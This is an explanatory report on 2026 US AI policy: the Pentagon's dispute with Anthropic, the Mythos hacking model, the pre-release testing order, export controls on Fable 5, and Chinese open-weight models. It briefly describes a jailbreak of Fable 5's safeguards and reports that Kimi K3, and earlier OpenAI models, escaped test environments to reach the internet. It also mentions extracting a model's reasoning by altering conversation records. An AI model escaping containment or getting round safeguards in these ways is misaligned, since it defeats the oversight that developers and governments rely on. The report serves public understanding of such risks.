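Doshi stressed that Trump had got nothing in return for the decision. Trump had met Xi weeks earlier, and China had already agreed to buy American soybeans. The National Security Strategy published the week before also gave little sign of rivalry. It first mentions China around page 19, whereas the 2017 strategy had made competition with China a central theme. The speakers at the briefing were hardly neutral, since none defended the sale and McGuire had helped to run Biden's chip policy. But some in the administration also opposed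 concessions to China. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, said that just before Trump met Xi, Rubio, Bessent and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had urged him not to make any. Alperovitch believed that most of the administration opposed the December decision and that Huang had won by calling the president almost daily.

Jessica Brandt, another speaker at the briefing, suggested renting computing power to Chinese companies instead of selling them chips. American cloud companies could cut off a customer at any time, each renewal would give Washington a chance to bargain, and the United States would earn money from both the chips and the cloud service. Renting would serve the sellers' stated aims better than selling, because Chinese companies would remain dependent instead of owning chips they could keep using after a quarrel. It would not satisfy people who want China to have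 less computing power, or who worry about what Chinese developers might build with it.

The approval also had a weakness when judged by its own aims. Trump had restricted the H20 in April and allowed its sale again in July, so no Chinese company could be sure that the H200 would still be available a year later. Chinese officials were already planning to limit imports so that Huawei would keep its customers. Companies that expect Washington or Beijing to cut off the supply will buy what they can and keep developing alternatives, as Chinese companies had done under the controls.

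## January to early June 2026: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the Mythos model and the executive order

In the first half of 2026 the Trump administration argued over whether an AI company could refuse the Pentagon certain uses of its model, and whether the government should see the strongest models before anyone else. Both arguments began with Anthropic, which wanted stricter chip controls than Trump did and had been the first frontier AI developer to run its models on the government's classified networks.

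### Two exceptions

Anthropic had supplied its model, Claude, to the American military since June 2024. By February 2026, months of negotiation with the Pentagon had stalled because the company would not allow Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's approval. The Pentagon would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use", according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, led the negotiations for the Pentagon, The Verge's *Pete Hegseth’s Pentagon AI bro squad includes a former Uber executive* reported.

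The company had a separate reason for each limit. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) calls mass surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, however well the software works. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because it thought current models were too unreliable for the job and a danger to American troops as well as civilians. It had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, so its position left room for such weapons later. This second objection is close to Richard Danzig's earlier warning that the Pentagon's own weapons might kill Americans without any enemy action.

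The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting the terms. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating its military policy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later told senators that "we follow the law and humans make decisions", according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. On this view, the law and the chain of command already limit military use of AI, and an unelected company should not add its own limits.

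That is a serious argument, since officers can hardly plan an operation around a tool whose maker might object halfway through. But "lawful" is a looser limit than it sounds, because the administration interprets the law for its own agencies until a court disagrees, and much intelligence work never reaches a court. Both sides were also arguing over uses that neither expected soon. Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, its two exceptions had not affected any mission.

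Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on Friday, February 27. TechRadar reported that he threatened to label it a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act if it refused. Biden had used the same law to make developers report their safety tests. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too risky to buy and the second that it is too important to do without.

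### The designation and the courts

Anthropic did not give way. Trump posted that every federal agency must immediately stop using its technology, and Hegseth wrote that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic" (Venable, *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, 2026). Neither post cited a legal authority (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*, 2026).

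A supply-chain-risk designation is meant to keep out products that an adversary might sabotage. Anthropic said that the government had historically reserved it for American adversaries and had never publicly applied it to an American company. It also said that Hegseth had no power to bar contractors from all dealings with the company, because the law covers only the use of Claude on Pentagon contracts. The formal notice, which arrived on March 4, was limited to that use, according to Amodei (2026) in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. Under that wording, for example, a company that built aircraft for the Air Force could still use Claude to run its payroll.

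The Pentagon had sent two letters under two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue twice, as *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk* explains. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in California sided with the company. But on April 8 three appeals judges in Washington declined to suspend the other designation, though they thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" and promised to decide quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) found the Washington panel far more sympathetic to the government.

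The Pentagon later reviewed the designation and upheld it, according to MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*. The Air Force issued an order to its contractors over the dispute in July and reversed it in August. On August 27 Lin ruled that the designation in her case was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for punishing the government's critics.

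Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after declaring it a risk, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was testing Anthropic's most powerful model that spring, according to several people who spoke to Defense One for *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). The tests alone don't prove bad faith, since an agency might reasonably examine a dangerous product whoever made it. But if the Pentagon had feared sabotage through Claude, it would have had little reason to pursue more business with the company.

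Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thought in May that the dispute had not yet set the spy agencies back, but he warned that it would become a "massive liability" if Hegseth kept it going out of wounded pride. Officials were circulating draft policies that would let the government use private technology without outside conditions, so the principle behind the dispute was spreading beyond one contract.

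### What Mythos could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and withheld it from the public. The model is very good at finding software flaws, and it can write attacks that exploit them without a person guiding each step. The most valuable flaws are "zero-days", which the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't patched. Mythos had found more than 10,000 of them, across every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let vetted organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software before others found them.

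Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reportedly fixed about 270 bugs with help from Mythos and other models. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, reports that Mozilla gave much of the credit to its "harnesses", the programs it built around the models to direct them and filter out false alarms. Mozilla had already found many complex bugs by using these harnesses with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. So part of the danger existed before Mythos, and withholding that model could not remove it.

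Even so, the effect on the administration was quick. In 2025 David Sacks had dismissed warnings about AI as the work of a "doomer industrial complex", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by early May 2026, fifteen months after Trump had set out to free AI from government constraints, the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the strongest models.

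Arguments about biological weapons and loss of control had never changed these officials' positions this much, probably in part because software flaws are easier to check. An engineer can confirm a reported bug in a few hours, and the patch is public proof that the bug was real. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a pandemic. The best laboratory trial had found novices with AI no more likely to finish the core tasks than novices without it, and no one had permanently lost control of an AI system.

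Officials also already knew China as a hacking threat. During Biden's term, Chinese hackers had broken into American communications networks, water systems and power grids in the campaigns known as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that China might be months away from its own cheaper equivalents of Mythos, which could greatly strengthen such attacks. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a rare joint warning about AI capable of crippling governments and businesses. "The timeline is not years, it is months", the alliance said, according to Axios.

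The danger was also part of some officials' responsibilities. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to banks and raised it with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who did not usually deal with AI policy. The two met Amodei in April. Wiles's interest helped reopen contact with Anthropic, according to Axios, less than two months after Trump had told every agency to drop the company.

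Finally, the spy agencies wanted this hacking ability for themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for advanced chips for the agencies, because officials feared that a shortage was making them fall behind in testing and using new models. A model that could help design a pathogen would have offered the agencies no comparable benefit. Hacking was therefore unusual among the dangers the catastrophic-risk camp had warned about, and officials' reaction to it is a poor guide to how they would react to the others.

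Sacks accepted the danger but told Fox Business in May that "the real issue is not what the American labs do", because Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking skills within about six months. He wanted the government to harden its systems in the meantime. If he was right about the six months, testing American models could give defenders only a short time to patch their systems, though even that would help those who used it.

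### Commerce or the intelligence agencies

The Commerce Department already had an office, CAISI, that could test models like Mythos. On May 5, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could also see what the safeguards would normally block. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

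The Office of the National Cyber Director, led by Sean Cairncross, instead wanted to build a large new testing center under the director of national intelligence. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku in the Washington Post, described the administration as sharply split over the plan and quoted a source who called the argument a "knife fight".

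Commerce officials argued that they had already built an evaluation system and hired people with advanced degrees in AI, according to passages of the Post's story in MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026). The Next Web reported that they also feared companies would stop volunteering their models if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would see American safety testing as a weapon. The argument for the intelligence agencies was that they know hacking better than anyone else in government. The Post expected them to examine security risks more closely, because Commerce under Trump had tried to help American companies compete with China. Some intelligence officials also wanted testing to be mandatory.

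Uren thought the spy agencies should take part in the process but not control all of it, because the NSA is not expert in biological or chemical weapons. Himes, who thought it would be "insane" to deny the NSA early access, wanted Commerce involved too. Both Commerce and the NSA also have motives that could distort their judgment. Commerce promotes American sales, and the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks, benefits from flaws that nobody else has found. A shared system would guard against both motives but would lead to more disputes like this one.

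CAISI's announcement of its agreements disappeared from the official website after three days. A source told Axios that the center's staff were ordered to remove it and given no explanation (*AI executive action stalled by infighting*). Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, found an error message there on May 11, and later a redirect to the center's general page. The Post's sources attributed the removal to sensitivity in the White House. The agreements probably survived, because officials still described CAISI as the government's main testing office in early June.

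That month, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings, according to *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). An end to publication would have hurt both camps, since the center's published work included the estimate that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind. CAISI and the British institute did publish their joint assessment of Kimi K3 later in the year.

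Neither side won outright. The June order omitted the proposed center and let the NSA director, rather than CAISI, decide which models need testing. In August, as the voluntary testing program was taking shape, the NSA's deputy director said "we want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). In October Trump gave the AI portfolio to the director of national intelligence, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026). CAISI, the Commerce Department's center, continued under a longer name, but by November its staff were informally reporting to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

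### From the cancelled signing to the June order

The idea of compulsory approval did not last long. Kevin Hassett called for a drug-style safety review in early May. Within hours, Wiles posted that Trump did not pick "winners and losers", and Hassett later denied that anyone wanted a "giant new bureaucracy". By May 8 the draft order did not require the government's approval, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026).

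Only a voluntary scheme remained, which Anthropic and OpenAI favored. On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited the heads of five technology companies to watch Trump sign it the next day. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

Sacks had left his White House post for the president's council of science advisers, but he had attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it, according to Fortune (2026). He then called Trump, though reports differ on whether this was on Wednesday night or Thursday morning. He argued that companies were already cooperating, that a review could slow them down and give China an edge, and that a voluntary system might one day become compulsory, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI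 That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg called too, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. Musk's company xAI had agreed sixteen days earlier to let CAISI test its models.

Politico also reported that several chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies, which may have been another, pettier reason. Trump's own explanation, that the order might get in the way of America's lead, matched what Sacks had told him.

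Frazier and Rozenshtein, two law professors who supported the order, conceded several of the objections. Companies that take part release their models later than those that do not. The government might also struggle to keep up, since developers had recently released six models in three months. And officials who help choose which "trusted partners" see a model early can favor some companies over others. But the professors thought that without an order the government would still demand access, privately and on terms that changed from case to case. Within two weeks of the signing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, so the government was still improvising rules even with the order in place.

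After the cancellation, Wiles led the effort to revive the order, with Bessent and Cairncross. In WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is At War With Itself Over AI Regulation*, an official said that settling the infighting "only matters if it gets Trump to yes". Trump signed the order in private on June 2.

Accounts of the June order often call it a weaker version of the May draft. The two texts are almost the same.

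| Subject | Draft of May | Order of June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before other trusted partners get the model | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Commerce's part in designing the scheme | Agencies consult the director of its standards institute | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through that director |
| Who decides which models the scheme covers | NSA director | NSA director |
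| What the benchmark measures | Hacking ability | Hacking ability |
| Compulsory licences | Text rules them out | Text rules them out |
| What happens if a model proves dangerous | No provision | No provision |

Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the versions "nearly identical". Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance now at the lobbying firm BGR, wrote that Sacks may have won the battle over timing but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed". This seems right about the text, but Sacks's allies did gain something, because removing two months of possible delay matters a lot when the American lead is between four and eight months.

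The 30 days also end when the developer shares the model with trusted partners, not when the public gets access. Neither text limits how long the partners may have exclusive access, so a developer could still wait much longer than a month before public release. It could also shorten both stages or skip them.

Both versions had a more important weakness. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, the day before the planned ceremony, that officials had put off deciding what to do if a test showed a model to be dangerous. Biden's 2024 memorandum had left the same gap. The June order also gave a central role to CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, although the administration had cut its staff by a third and wanted to cut another $700 million from its budget, according to the Brennan Center.

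### Three factions and two camps

A week after the cancelled ceremony, Nerozzi and Cai's Politico article *Internal factions in Trump administration clash over AI policy direction* described three White House factions, grouped around Sacks, Hegseth and Wiles. Wiles's group, which included Bessent, wanted companies to give the government a first look voluntarily.

Sacks fits the China-competition camp well. Hegseth and Michael wanted limits favored by the catastrophic-risk camp, but their reason was competition with China. WIRED's sources said, however, that the Pentagon had let others lead on the executive order and that Michael cared more about getting early access for the military. An official can want both early access to a model and limits on others' access, because the two aims are complementary.

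In February they demanded that Anthropic lift its limits on what the Pentagon could do with AI, and in May they reportedly wanted more limits on who else could have it. Both positions were more about government control of AI than about its dangers. The old division over whether China or AI itself is the greater threat leaves out the question of whether companies or the government should decide how people use the technology. Anthropic and Hegseth disagreed on that question, though both wanted to stay ahead of China and feared what Mythos could do in the wrong hands.

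Bessent and Wiles are even harder to assign to a camp. Their known worry was an attack on the financial system, which could do enormous damage without causing mass casualties. Bessent was also expected to lead talks with Beijing on AI rules, which hard-line members of the China-competition camp would dislike. In the reports on these weeks, no faction argued mainly from the risk of engineered pathogens or loss of control. Officials who might have done so had been fired in 2025 or had gone to work outside the government. The government revived testing before release, which the catastrophic-risk camp had wanted since 2023, but the officials responsible were not from that camp, and their order covered only the danger that had alarmed them.

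Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the populist right urged Trump to go further and make tests of powerful models mandatory. They had no faction of their own among the officials Politico described, so the strongest demand for regulation in Trump's coalition came from outside the White House.

Opponents of regulation were also losing their positions in the White House. Sacks had already moved to the advisory council, and Sriram Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June, leaving Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council to argue their case there. Dean Ball, who had helped write the AI Action Plan, had gone to OpenAI, and in July a senior Pentagon official publicly attacked his views on regulation, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026).

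## June to December 2026: Chinese open-weight models, controls on American models and the new AI task force

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos but with added safeguards meant to stop people from hacking with it. Three days later Commerce Secretary Lutnick restricted it with an export order. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that Washington had never applied such controls to AI models, only to the chips used to train them. Biden's diffusion rule would have covered some models, but it never took effect.

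### A jailbreak and a 90-minute deadline

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan 2026) traces the order back to Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a way around its safeguards (a "jailbreak") and reported it to Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Bessent, which he did the same day. He added that the hacking skills of every company's frontier models worried him.

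The next day officials told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw its models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. Lutnick's letter, which arrived just after 5 p.m., required government approval before any user abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Under the government's "deemed export" standard, giving a foreigner inside the United States access to controlled technology counts as exporting it. The order therefore covered foreign customers in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. The company could not check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

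According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic said this had turned up only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Officials thought Anthropic had not taken the warning seriously. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) cites a senior official who blamed the company's reaction for the controls. Officials told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

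The distrust had started earlier and was partly about China. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. News reports identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecoms firm when officials asked. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

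An order based on nationality addresses concerns about China better than concerns about jailbreaks. A jailbreak works for anyone who knows it, and Lutnick's letter would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5. The order prevented misuse by Americans only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones and had to block everyone.

The Commerce Department probably also chose to send an "is-informed" letter because it was fast. Such a letter privately tells one company that it needs a licence, and it does not require approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, explained the procedure to a House committee in July, according to S&P Global (2026). He denied that a phone call had caused the order and said the department had evaluated the risks itself.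 Both a call and an evaluation may have mattered, but the letter came little more than a day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent. Anthropic says the government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". The laws behind it were not designed for a public service whose users never receive the software, and courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

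The catastrophic-risk camp had wanted someone in government to be able to stop a dangerous release. Neither Biden's memorandum nor the order Trump signed on June 2 had created that power, but Lutnick used it anyway on June 12. Anthropic supports giving the government the ability to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It instead received a private letter, with no published standard that any company could try to meet.

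### How the models came back

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but talks stalled two days later. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think is impossible with current models. David Sacks sided with the government, writing that "the ball is in Anthropic's court", although he also warned that month against departing from a strategy of winning through innovation. By June 18 the two sides were working on a common way to judge how dangerous a given jailbreak is. WIRED reported that CAISI staff met Anthropic's engineers for weeks until they agreed on safeguards that satisfied the government. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, *US lifts export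 controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026).

By then the order had created doubts abroad about relying on American AI. Saif Khan, who helped design the 2022 chip controls, predicted that much of the world would now "at least on the margin, prefer Chinese open-weight models", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). His prediction is consistent with his work on the chip controls, which concentrated on goods with no foreign substitute, because a customer who loses an American model can download a Chinese one the same day.

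The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released its model GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. Sakana, a leading Japanese lab, promoted a model "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser present these launches as responses to Washington. The models must have been in training before the order, so it can have changed only their marketing and perhaps the timing of their release. But the marketing matters to officials who measure success by market share, and the order damaged their program directly. A technology industry source told Axios that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if Washington could switch it off (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

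The episode also put pressure on companies to follow the voluntary path laid out in the June 2 order. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not. Two people told CNBC that in mid-July the administration also began deciding which companies could use new frontier models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves releases (ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Kessler's committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to all of them.

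### The vacancy at CAISI

Chris Fall resigned as director of CAISI on July 20, after three months in the post and less than three weeks after Fable 5 returned. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Quartz (2026), but a department official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). WIRED called the departure abrupt and noted that it followed weeks of effort to get stronger safeguards from Anthropic. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick that the White House had ousted Fall, according to public reporting (Khanna 2026). The public record doesn't show which account is right. A planned temporary appointment would explain Fall's short tenure, but not why the department had no permanent successor ready.

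Fall's predecessor, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, lost the job in April after only four days, and Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that the halt to the center's public reports, which Senator Budd had questioned in June, was meant to last while the new executive order took effect. Arvind Raman, who runs the standards institute that houses CAISI, became acting director.

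The center also had less to show than its British counterpart. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Some of CAISI's work may be classified, so the comparison could be unfair. The vacancy came in the same week as a dispute over a Chinese model, when officials from both camps needed to know what that model could do.

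### Kimi K3 and an argument with "ten sides"

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and promised to publish its weights on July 27. Within days, the argument in Washington had shifted from a closed American model to this open Chinese one.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Fable 5. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which avoids most of the expensive training the stronger model needed. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and Kratsios defended the practice in general. But he objected to "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of American models, as Axios reported in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). He said Moonshot had switched between different ways of reaching the models to avoid detection. He added that it had bought servers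 with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and had probably trained its models on them in Thailand, according to DW (2026).

Moonshot replied that K3's performance came from original improvements to its design. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the charge and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied his company's. If Kratsios was right about Thailand, Moonshot was using the kind of third-country route that the abandoned diffusion rule was supposed to block.

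Some officials had wanted to act against Chinese models for at least a year. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes four proposals from 2025. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese labs on the Entity List and drafted rules against their models under its powers to protect supply chains. The NSA and the National Cyber Director considered a public warning. The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked all four. By July 2026 one of them, Sriram Krishnan, had left, and the officials who wanted to act could cite K3 as a new argument.

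| Official | On Chinese open-weight models | Other aims |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Bessent, Treasury | Supports open models in general, but threatens sanctions or the Entity List for covert distillation | Runs trade relations with China; wants America and its allies to build their own open models faster |
| Sean Cairncross, National Cyber Director | Takes a harder line than most and concentrates on stopping distillation | Has White House authority to draft a policy on the security risks |
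| Howard Lutnick, Commerce | Played down K3, citing his staff's tests | Considers incentives for American labs to publish open models; controls the Entity List |
| David Sacks, outside adviser | Opposes bans and wants a hands-off approach | Wants American companies to keep releasing quickly |

Sacks thought bans would mainly help OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue". He wrote that the leading closed labs wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". A source close to the administration partly supported him, telling Axios that the big labs or their allies proposed a ban on open models every three to five months. His objection is strong against a ban on using Chinese models, which would remove cheap rivals whether or not they had copied anything, but weaker against penalties for distillation, which would affect only labs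 that copy.

A senior White House official told WIRED, "It's not an argument with two sides, it's an argument with ten sides". Officials disagreed about whether distillation is theft, whether an open model without safeguards is dangerous regardless of who made it, whether restrictions would protect or weaken American companies, and how much trouble to risk with Beijing before Xi's planned visit in September. With little coordination between departments, officials took their proposals one by one to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, whose decision was usually final.

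Treasury officials worried about a smaller version of the loss of control that concerned the catastrophic-risk camp, even as their secretary made the loudest threats against Chinese labs. WIRED reported that the department was concentrating on the risk of AI "going rogue", because a model that closed out trading positions by mistake, or got into a big bank's confidential data, could crash the economy.

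The administration did less than it had threatened. Trump had threatened to block American access to Chinese models, according to DW. Wiles, Bessent and Lutnick discussed sanctions and trade bans for weeks, then held back after protests from Silicon Valley, The Decoder reported in *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. By mid-October no Chinese open-weight developer was on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). The threat was already doubtful when Bessent made it in July, because the Commerce Department had added no names to the list since October 2025, its longest pause since 2008.

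In November the Treasury and Kratsios's office were discussing a milder measure that would make American companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models, three people told Reuters (AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). The rule would cover companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). The officials hoped to discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing.

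### Where the two fears point to the same measure

K3 worried people for reasons that different camps used to raise separately. It came from a Chinese company, it was cheap, anyone could download it, and it had few safeguards. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that this combination delighted technologists and alarmed national security officials. The joint American and British test in July found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

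In August K3 escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet, much as OpenAI's models had done in July. A researcher said it was very good at following a goal "by any means necessary". In a letter, Khanna cited the escape, the weak safeguards and the shrinking American lead as reasons for stronger testing. He also wanted CAISI to resume publishing its findings on how far Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's propaganda. Officials who care only about China could sign the letter, as could those who care only about AI accidents.

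The case for some measures is much stronger than for others because they address both the fear of Chinese competition and the fear of catastrophe. Stopping distillation makes it harder for Chinese companies to catch up, and it slows the arrival of models that have the original model's abilities without its safeguards. In October Anthropic said that its models were the target of industrial-scale distillation attempts. Zhou reported that the company had stopped users from altering the record of a conversation, which was a way to extract the model's reasoning. Putting a lab on the Entity List would also address both fears, because losing access to American chips, software and cloud services would make the lab's next model harder to build.

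Rules about who may use Chinese models in the United States would take customers from Moonshot and reduce American dependence on China, which is what the China-competition camp wants. The catastrophic-risk camp would gain little beyond having fewer companies run poorly protected software, because K3's weights are already online and procurement rules or disclosure forms won't stop hackers from using the model.

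### How long is the American lead?

Estimates of the American lead are usually given in months. An eight-month lead means that a Chinese model does about as well as the best American models did eight months earlier. The estimate depends on which abilities the testers choose and whether they compare released models or the models companies have in their laboratories.

| Estimate | What it compares | How people used it |
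|---|---|---|
| About eight months (CAISI, spring 2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the best American models, in the Commerce Department's own tests | As a sign that the United States was ahead, though perhaps only slightly |
| Six to nine months (Sacks, June) | America and China in general | To argue against slowing American companies |
| Advantage largely gone (Stanford's AI Index) | The quality of Chinese and American models over the past year | To warn that restrictions help China |
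| Well behind in hacking (CAISI and the British institute, July) | Kimi K3 with other frontier models | To argue against a ban |
| Three to six months (experts cited by Khanna, August) | The leading models' technical abilities | To argue that CAISI needs a permanent director |

Most of these figures, including the British institute's four to seven months for open-weight models, fall between three and nine months, so they differ less than they seem to. The main exception is Stanford's AI Index, which Axios discussed alongside the estimate from Sacks in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Benchmark scores can overstate how far China has caught up, because China still lacks the most advanced chips and the accompanying computing infrastructure.

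Unreleased models could make the gap larger or smaller than estimated. Sacks wrote in July that it is larger "when you factor in what's in the lab". Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, thought Chinese developers might also be hiding strong models and that it was arrogant to assume otherwise.

In June, Sacks cited an American lead of six to nine months as a reason not to waste time. In July he called for an end to the "Kimi Panic" because American models were still ahead and, he thought, would stay ahead "as long as we keep releasing". The two statements are compatible, because a real but short lead is a reason not to slow American companies and also makes a ban on Chinese models look unnecessary.

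For the catastrophic-risk camp, a short American lead makes testing and patching more urgent, and a long one leaves more time for them. Either camp can therefore use a short or a long estimate to support a policy it already favours. The estimates matter most to officials between the two camps, such as Bessent, who said in May that an AI safety protocol with China was possible only because the United States was ahead, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*.

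### A testing framework that omits open models

On August 3 the administration announced that it had finished the testing framework required by the June 2 order, but it did not publish the text. The next day officials met AI companies at the White House, reportedly including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had already seen a draft and suggested changes, as Gioino reported in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (2026).

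Companies may submit a closed model before release, and the government reviews it under security terms both accept. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the text explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. A voluntary scheme could hardly have included K3 in any case. One person familiar with the talks said American companies take part because they want to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that".

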